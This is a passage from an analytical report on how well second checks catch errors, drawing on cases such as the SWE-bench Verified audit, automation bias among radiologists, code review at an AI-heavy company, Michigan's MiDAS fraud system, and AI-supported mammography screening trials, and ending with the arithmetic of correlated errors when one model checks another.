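The main drawback is delay. With four groups starting six months apart, hospitals wait an average of nine months. If each hospital has 500 recommendations for surgery a year, 15,000 recommendations miss the second opinion they would have had if every hospital had started immediately. At the forecast effect of 5.6 per 100, the delay leads to about 840 needless operations, with an 80 percent range of 400 to 1,800. Far fewer of these are due to the staggered start if the insurer couldn't have trained enough second surgeons to start everywhere at once, since some hospitals would have had to wait anyway.

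Waiting hospitals must also supply data for a programme they don't yet have, and their managers may resent the lottery. The comparison can understate deterrence if surgeons at waiting hospitals become careful early because they know review is coming or already face it at another hospital. An insurer can reduce this problem by placing hospitals that share surgeons in the same group, but that leaves fewer independent groups to compare and makes the estimate less precise.

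## When people check automated outputs

In the insurer's forecast, more than half of the benefit came from surgeons who held back recommendations because they expected a colleague to question them. Software that follows fixed rules doesn't become more careful because someone will review its output. The people who build or run it might, but they might also take less care if they count on a reviewer to catch mistakes. The benefit of checking a machine's decisions therefore depends mostly on the four terms of the accounting rule.

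Software also repeats its mistakes. A surgeon who misjudges one patient may judge the next correctly, but a faulty rule gives the same wrong answer in every case it applies to.

Case selection, thoroughness and consultation also matter when people check automated outputs, but the type of evidence differs for each. Records from real organisations show how case selection distorts error rates, and how much less people review when machines produce more. The claim that people accept wrong answers because a machine gave them rests mainly on laboratory studies. The main evidence on consultation at scale comes from one state programme, with no controlled comparison.

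### Case selection in a coding benchmark

AI companies have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, to compare models. A model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests pass or fail it. The tests are the first check, and a person's review of whether they are fair is the second.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a check. The company, which had put the set together in 2024, picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

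- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details of how the programmer wrote the solution. One required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 7 had assorted faults.

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of the 500. The true share could be higher, because the engineers did not audit the other 362. If 5 percent of those were also flawed, the total would be about 100, or 20 percent.

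The audit doesn't support applying its 59.4 percent rate of flawed problems to the whole set, which would give 297. OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems because models often failed them, and an unfair test is one reason a capable model keeps failing. The House subcommittee made a similar mistake in 1976 when it applied the disagreement rate among New York's second-opinion patients to all American surgery.

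OpenAI's opening summary says that all 82 problems have tests that reject correct solutions, but its fuller account also counts faulty problem descriptions. The two groups with clearly unfair tests, of 49 and 26 problems, make up 15 percent of the full set. The audited figure of 59.4 percent is also not the share of wrong decisions, because an unfair test can still rightly fail a solution that doesn't work.

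The unaudited problems may have different faults. Tests so lenient that they pass code that doesn't work are more likely to occur in problems that models usually solve, so an audit of failures will mostly miss them. A model can also pass an unfair test if it saw the answer in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and that every model it examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts.

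Before the company settled on the 500 problems, three human experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, but at least 82 flawed problems still got through. The engineers who checked the problems later knew which ones a strong model kept failing, information the first reviewers lacked. Choosing cases this way finds errors efficiently, but estimating how common errors are also requires a random sample.

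The flaws matter most when scores are high. If the 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, so comparing leading models' scores was of little use for finding their remaining weaknesses.

### Automation bias in the laboratory

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer that one would have rejected after examining the matter oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. In the accounting rule, automation bias lowers *d*, the chance that a checker spots an error.

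In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

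The last column of the table, calculated from the study's results, gives the share of images each group would rate correctly if the suggestion were wrong 30 percent of the time, as it was for the later 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent | 62 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent | 64 percent |
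| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent | 71 percent |

Accepting every suggestion would have given the correct answer 70 percent of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. They rejected some wrong suggestions, but they also chose the wrong category in about 18 percent of the images where the suggestion was correct. At those rates, even they would improve on the machine only if it were wrong more than 28 percent of the time. Inexperienced radiologists would improve on it only if it were wrong more than about half the time.

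Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can differ little in practice, so some of the mistakes would not have harmed a patient. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of correct suggestions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that correct advice raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. That can't be true of anyone who was already right more than a tenth of the time, so the figure is presumably a ratio of odds. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, ten times the odds means being right 91 percent of the time.

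Large language models may also make wrong answers more persuasive by explaining them fluently and confidently. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of overreliance in a randomised simulation where doctors received spoken AI suggestions while still interviewing the patient.

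Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. The same paper cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model did well on its own. Presumably the doctors ignored some of its good answers or didn't know how to get them.

A trial in ordinary clinics found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients used the chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than guessing. They found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. However, the notes would also have been similar if doctors had barely read the chatbot's output. The researchers didn't deliberately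 give doctors wrong advice, so the trial can't show how many errors doctors would have caught.

It isn't clear whether laboratory results overstate or understate how often people miss automated errors at work. A doctor with a real patient has more to lose from a mistake than a volunteer in an experiment, and so may check more carefully. But real systems are usually wrong far less than 30 percent of the time, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Ordinary checkers also have less time than volunteers.

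### Code review under a mandate to double output

Programmers provide some of the best field evidence on how thoroughly people check, because their software records each review. A developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews it before it merges into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told the company to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

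Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The counts in the table are approximate because they come from applying the shares in He and colleagues' paper to that growth in volume.

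| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 percent | 21 percent | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 percent | 32 percent | 11 | 99 |
| Automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent | 19 | 260 |
| All pull requests | | | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold, so the share of changes checked by a person fell sharply. This was partly deliberate, because the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

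The reviews that remained also seem to have become shallower. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Careful reviewers may have found nothing to say about some of these changes. But the median change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer who spent the same hours as before would have had well under half the time for each line.

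Reviewers did not give AI-written changes less attention than other changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. They took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, though this includes any time spent waiting in a queue. The pressure came from the total volume of changes, which affected reviews of all code.

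He and colleagues describe merge rates as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that the rate fell from 91 to 85 percent. Neither a flat rate nor a small drop shows that reviewers caught as many errors as before. A merge rate is roughly 100 percent minus the disagreement rate, so it can stay the same if the code gets worse while reviewers become more lenient.

A *revert*, which undoes a merged change, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the original reviewer. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features. A sudden, large increase in obvious faults is therefore unlikely.

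A steady revert rate doesn't rule out faults that surface slowly or that nobody has time to find. Suppose 4 in every 100 merged changes are faulty and developers soon notice and revert a quarter of them, giving a revert rate of 1 percent. If hurried review lets through 8 faulty changes in every 100 and busier developers notice only an eighth of them, the rate is still 1 percent, but the number of faults left in the code rises from 3 to 7. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

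*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public software projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few very active people. Contributors the paper classes as fleet operators had the lowest review rates, below 30 percent. However, only about half of their pull requests were reviewed even in early 2024, before these AI tools were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

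*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI assistance closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Yet in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, though all five agents' pull requests merged faster. Review evidently varies between projects, and more comments may reflect code that needs more correction.

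He's group studied a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools, but forecasters can apply the same basic arithmetic elsewhere. If machines triple the number of first decisions and the number of checkers rises by half, checkers have to review a smaller share of decisions or spend less time on each, unless they work longer hours.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

A doctor who questions a colleague's plan for a caesarean can discuss the patient with that colleague. A reviewer can't do the same with an automated system that gives no reasons, and may also lack the authority to overrule it. Both problems arose in Michigan, where the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to accuse people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015.

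*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants, describes how the system worked. It compared what employers and claimants had reported and, when the two didn't match, sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant said any mistake had been unintentional. The system then issued notices, demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages.

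The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. Its notices didn't explain why the agency thought a claimant had acted deliberately, so the claimant had little to rebut.

The most quoted error rate is 93 percent. It comes from a partial review in which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a wider review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

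| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85 percent | 44 percent |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. The computer had often detected a real overpayment but wrongly classed it as intentional. The agency was also reviewing its own earlier work, so these rates are not independent measurements.

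Differences between the cases, rather than the investigators' work, probably explain much of the gap between 85 and 44 percent. The agency didn't refer cases at random, and those it referred may have had stronger evidence to begin with. If 85 percent of the accusations in the referred cases had also been wrong at the start, and investigators never cleared a real fraudster, they would have had to clear 86 percent of the people wrongly accused to bring the share down to 44 percent. That would mean about 62,000 cleared cases, nearly as many as all the findings in the review.

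The court record gives another reason to doubt that investigators added much. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same rules as the computer, including the one that treated a failure to reply as fraud. Even a careful investigator would therefore have repeated many of the computer's mistakes.

The data MiDAS used could also be faulty. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that some records did not transfer properly from the old computer and that MiDAS couldn't read forms claimants had faxed. An investigator who looked only at the MiDAS screen would have missed the same documents. Judges who heard appeals saw the claimants' own copies, and by mid-2014 several had thrown out accusations for this reason.

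Appeals were the most independent check, but they resolved only about 7 percent of fraud findings from the period (4,955, compared with 62,784 that went unchallenged). Even if judges had cleared everyone who appealed, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings now known. Many claimants did not learn of the accusation in time because notices went to old addresses or to online accounts they had stopped using.

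FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to the state auditor, judges upheld only 8 percent of the agency's findings of misrepresentation. The other 92 percent includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The 92 percent figure is therefore no better than the 93 percent figure as an estimate for all findings.

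A consulting firm, CSG, had proposed that the system recommend a decision and an examiner review it. The examiner would need a manager's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree. That rule makes agreeing easier, so a busy examiner may let a doubtful accusation stand to avoid the extra step. CSG had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. The agency went further and let the computer decide many cases by itself.

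Even the record of who had decided a case was unreliable. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant, but the computer log marked each step as automatic, and the steps took place seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Anyone who measures coverage from official records needs to establish what counts as a human review.

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the system issue fraud findings. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the agency said that trained staff now investigated and decided every case, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state later passed a law banning fraud findings without human verification. A Ford School explainer (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and describes a $20 million settlement.

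### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws like Michigan's can do harm. He says people generally can't perform the oversight these laws require, yet the laws make a flawed system look acceptable and shift blame from the officials who chose it to the front-line workers who failed to catch its mistakes. He would instead require an agency to justify using the system at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before using it.

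Michigan's figures give this argument some support. The agency later reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled. A law that required only that a person take part would have allowed all of these findings.

The computer did even worse alone, so weak human review can still prevent some harm. If the law requires review, a wrongly accused person can also enforce that requirement. Green's proposal partly addresses these objections, since he wants stronger safeguards before a system starts, not unsupervised machines. But it helps less where officials won't withdraw a system already in use.

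Another reply to Green is that Michigan ran MiDAS for nearly two years without a law requiring human verification, so the agency evidently didn't need one to make the system look legitimate. His argument is stronger where officials would have rejected a system if they couldn't promise that a person would check it. That part is hard to test because few cases show what officials would have done without that promise.

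A stricter rule could also specify what reviewers must do. Michigan's later practice of contacting the claimant or employer gave staff a chance to find information the computer lacked, which just signing its recommendation would not have done. Such checks cost more, and an agency that adopted the software to save money may be reluctant to pay for them.

Testing MiDAS before relying on it would have taken little work. If 85 percent of its unreviewed findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained at least 11 wrong ones more than 99.9 percent of the time. A few staff members with access to the paper files and permission to ignore the computer's rules could have checked 20 findings in the system's first weeks.

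## When the second checker is a machine

A program that reviews decisions checks the last case of the day in the same way as the first, and running it on another thousand cases costs little. It therefore avoids several problems that weaken human checks at scale, including hurried reviews, attention that fades when errors are rare, and deference between colleagues. But all four terms of the accounting rule can still fall. The program may be unable to read some cases (c), and new sites may have fewer errors to find (e). It may miss more errors because its input has changed or because it makes the same mistakes as the first decider (d). And a person usually still decides whether to act on the cases it flags (a).

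Breast screening is a good place to see which of these matter, because radiologists have worked with two generations of checking software.

### Computer-aided detection

American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, while clinics in most other countries use two. Two readers find more small cancers than one, according to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), but they cost more. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, was a cheap substitute for the second reader. The software marked suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist decided whether any mattered.

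Early tests were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women who had been told their screening was clear. Thirty-one of these women later had an *interval cancer*, a cancer that appears between screenings. With CAD, the share of cancers the radiologists identified rose from 32.2 to 42.1 percent. The share of cancer-free cases they wanted to recall for more tests also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 percent.

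Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) then studied what happened in ordinary clinics. NEJM Clinician reports that they analysed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the sites began using CAD during that time. At those sites, specificity, the share of cancer-free women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 such women. Biopsies rose by 19.7 percent and the rate of cancer detection did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

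By then CAD was being used on millions of women. In Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, Fenton said it was unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits. He and his colleagues also wanted larger studies, and seven sites in their first years with a new tool are a limited sample. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a study by Gromet's group, which found that CAD helped a single reader detect more cancers with only a small increase in recalls.

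Lehman and colleagues (2015) ran the larger study, which covered 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3 percent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was almost the same (91.6 and 91.4 percent). The extra false alarms had gone, but CAD still brought no benefit. Radiologists may have learned to ignore its marks, which would fit both studies, but the studies made different comparisons and neither proves it.

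Radiologists would have had good reason to disregard the software's marks. In the early test, it marked at least one spot on 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases, or 82 percent, and it marked about half of the cancers. If a radiologist in ordinary screening misses one cancer in every 1,000 mammograms, and the software performs as it did in the test, only about one marked mammogram in 1,600 would contain a missed cancer that the mark could help catch. A mark was far more likely to indicate cancer in the test, where a quarter of the cases had it.

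*Breast Imaging*, an account of practice at one breast centre, also attributes the problem to the many false marks radiologists had to reject, which made them lose confidence in the software. CAD was not subject to fatigue and had nearly full coverage, but errors were so rare in ordinary screening that *a* probably fell sharply.

### MASAI and the choice of one reader or two

Newer systems are trained on very large sets of mammograms and score each examination for how suspicious it looks. The strongest evidence on them comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists.

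The software in MASAI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. It therefore selected which examinations got a second human check and did part of the checking itself.

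*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, a relative increase of 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent). With AI support, they also did 44 percent fewer readings. If every woman would otherwise have had two readings, this reduction means about 88 percent had only one.

The final results cover the two years after screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. News coverage, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presented this as a 12 percent reduction. The uncertainty range runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent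 more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did narrowly establish that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 percent, which is what the researchers had set out to test.

The raw counts raise a further question.

| Cancers in MASAI | With AI support | Two radiologists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Appeared in the next two years | 82 | 93 | −11 |
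| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so most of the 65 extra cancers probably had undetected counterparts in the other group. Some of those will presumably be found at the women's next screening, in which case the software brought similar diagnoses forward by a couple of years. Others might never cause harm, and finding cancers like these leads to unnecessary treatment. The trial's results don't yet show how many are of each kind.

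The surplus also inflates the trial's figure for sensitivity with AI support. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that radiologists found at screening, was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without. If all 65 extra cancers were ones that would not have surfaced within two years, leaving them out would reduce the AI figure to about 77 percent. Still, specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, and the trial replaced a human second reading for nearly nine women in ten without a measurable loss, which few programmes with human second checkers could show if they dropped one.

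### PRAIM and routine use

In Germany, two radiologists continued to read every mammogram, and the software acted as an additional check. The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It used software from Vara, a company whose staff were among the paper's authors.

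The Vara software tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as normal in the radiologist's list. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it showed nothing until the radiologist had given an opinion. If that opinion was "normal", it showed an alert with the suspicious area outlined, which the radiologist could accept or reject. If either radiologist ultimately found the examination suspicious, the case went to a conference of both readers and a head radiologist, who decided whether to recall the woman.

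| Women screened with the software | 260,739 |
|---|---|
| Software judged the case highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis that the radiologist's first opinion would not have produced. This is the clearest difference from CAD, which marked most normal mammograms. Radiologists accepted 48 percent of the alerts. Michigan's Medicaid patients and Latin America's obstetricians followed about the same share of objections. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also flagged cancers.

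After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (range 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls did not rise. But the study wasn't randomised, and radiologists chose case by case whether to open the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal quickly, then switched to their old viewer for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group, so the unadjusted figures, 6.4 and 6.0, understate the benefit. More than half of the reported increase depends on the adjustment. The researchers tested their method on a comparison that should have shown no effect and found almost none, which is reassuring.

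The same habit reduced the software's coverage in practice, even though it analysed every woman's images. In the comparison group were 3,140 highly suspicious cases for which no radiologist could see an alert. If those had yielded cancers at the same rate as the others, radiologists would have found about 160 more cancers. This estimate is rough because radiologists may have read such cases with extra care.

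The "normal" tags may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the group with the software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations. In the comparison group, where they couldn't see the tag, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, they would have found 36 in the software group. Chance or the radiologists' selection of cases could explain the gap of 16, but so could automation bias. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds reading an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds reading one without a tag. Most programmes would accept a possible loss of this size in return for the 204 cancers found through the alerts.

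Longer use may affect radiologists and other doctors in ways that PRAIM would not detect, because it covered radiologists' first months with the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy (examination of the bowel with a camera). After using detection software routinely, doctors working without it found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they began using it. The study's design is weak, but if using a checker makes doctors less skilled, they will make more errors for it to catch.

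### Has the benefit lasted outside the trial?

The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI in routine mammography screening in November 2021. One senior radiologist read each low-scoring mammogram and two read the others with AI support, according to *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. The cutoff for a low score was 5 at first and 7 later.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | Capital Region, Denmark |
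|---|---|---|---|
| How the comparison was made | Random assignment | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Before and after |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 118,997 |
| Human readers with AI | One or two | Two | One or two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Relative increase | 29 percent | 18 percent | 17 percent |
| Readings saved | 44 percent | None | 33.5 percent |

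In Denmark, recalls also fell from 3.1 to 2.5 percent of women, according to AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases*. The gain in cancers found has carried over to routine use in two countries. It was smaller than in MASAI but well within MASAI's margin of error, and the three programmes routed cases differently. CAD had shown no such gain by this stage.

Finding more cancers isn't the goal in itself, though. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct that may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. In Denmark, the shares of invasive cancer before and after AI was introduced imply that about half of the increase was non-invasive. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*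 adds that the Danish follow-up, at least 180 days, was too short to count the cancers that radiologists missed. MASAI therefore remains the main evidence on interval cancers, but several Swedish regions have already introduced AI-supported reading, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*.

### When the images change

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of studies published up to 2025, found that the accuracy of AI software varies widely between programmes. It measured accuracy as the chance that the software scores a random cancer case above a random healthy one. The average was 0.89, but a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. Estimates of the share of interval cancers that AI could have spotted on the earlier mammogram vary even more, from about 5 to 78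 percent, according to Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026).

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which British researchers saw one cause of this variation directly. They tested Google's software on the records of 115,973 women screened by five services in 2015 and 2016. The software found more cancers than the first human reader and would have recalled 6.5 percent of women. The team then ran it at 12 live screening sites in London in 2023, without showing its results to anyone treating patients.

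Within about two weeks, the software had flagged 11.3 percent of women for recall at one service and 12.3 percent at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The software ranked cases as well as before, but the images had changed since 2016 and the old threshold no longer suited them. The earlier records had contained a warning, because recall rates were 10.9 percent on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3 percent on an older one. After the researchers raised the threshold, the software's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

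A human reader who moved to a new hospital would probably notice that the images looked different and adjust. The software applied the same threshold to every image until somebody intervened. Excess recalls show up quickly. If the software had instead begun to miss cancers, it might have taken years to find out, because the 9,266 women in the live test had only 73 cancers between them. A silent run like this one does less harm than a bad launch, but it can't measure missed cancers well unless it is much larger.

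Updates can also change a checker after its trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figure stayed at about 45 percent. By that measure, the update did not make the program better at finding cancers that radiologists miss, which is the purpose of a second check.

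### When radiologists overrule the software

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records from two London centres to examine how often people overrule a machine when it is right. The researchers replaced the second human reader with Google's software and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to settle the resulting disagreements as they would in a clinic. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed cases that both readers had marked for recall.

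| Share of cancers that the process would have recalled | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100 percent | 92.6 percent | 99.1 percent | 92.3 percent |
| Interval cancers | 15.4 percent | 5.9 percent | 32.4 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8 percent | 5.5 percent | 34.0 percent | 8.1 percent |

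With the software, twice as many interval cancers were put forward for recall as with two people, but the arbitrators rejected recall for nearly three-quarters of them. They mostly approved recall for the cancers that were easier to see. So *a* was high for errors the arbitrators could recognise once these were pointed out, and low for errors they still couldn't see. A different kind of checker would be most useful for the errors they couldn't see.

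The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer, sometimes with good reason. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the software had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators were right to reject that spot, even though there was cancer elsewhere in the image. In 24 cases the software had marked the cancer and nothing else. Giving the software the final say would not solve the problem, because arbitration also cut false alarms from 118 to 32 per 1,000 women without cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators might accept the software's findings more often if it explained them better.

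Overall, the person and the software together did about as well as two people. They needed half as many first readings, but 53 percent more arbitrations. If an arbitration counts as five ordinary readings, using the software cut reading time by about 40 percent.

Other programmes keep both human readers and add the software as a third. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, a case went to the consensus conference if the software scored it high enough, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the usual two readers. Adding the software as a third reader avoids the risk of losing a good human check, but saves no labour.

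### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Breast screening involves answering one question about one kind of image. General practice is harder to check because the errors could be anywhere. Penda Health, a social enterprise that has run clinics in Nairobi since 2012, has been trying for years to check this kind of care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied its current tool, AI Consult, in which a language model reviews the clinician's decisions.

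Penda had learned from two earlier systems. The first put decision trees into the electronic medical record to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions, but its coverage was low because it couldn't deal with the variety of patients who came in. The second was an early version of a language model tool that could comment on almost any visit, and Penda saw some improvement in care after introducing it. But clinicians who get a comment on every patient soon stop reading the comments, which is the same problem that had made CAD fail. Penda concluded that the tool had to appear only at key decision points, and that its own staff had to work with clinicians to get them to use it.

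That second requirement matters for a forecast because a clinic group that buys the same model gets its coverage and its ability to spot errors, but not the staff who persuade clinicians to act on its output. If those staff raise *a* from 0.3 to 0.6 (invented figures), a buyer without them gets half the benefit from the same software.

### When one model checks another

In some workplaces, AI alone does both the original work and the second check. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote most code changes, and some changes were accepted after only AI review. It is then unclear whether the check is independent, because two models may make the same mistakes.

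Let p1 be the chance that the first model gets a case wrong and p2 the chance that the second does. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one model's error says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Then:

P(both wrong) = p1p2 + r√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

Suppose two models are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of cases, so the second model catches 90 percent of the first model's errors. If r is 0.5, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points. Both are then wrong in 5.5 percent of cases, and the second model catches only 45 percent of the first model's errors, though its accuracy has not changed.

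When the two error rates are equal, the share of errors caught simplifies to:

d = (1 − p)(1 − r)

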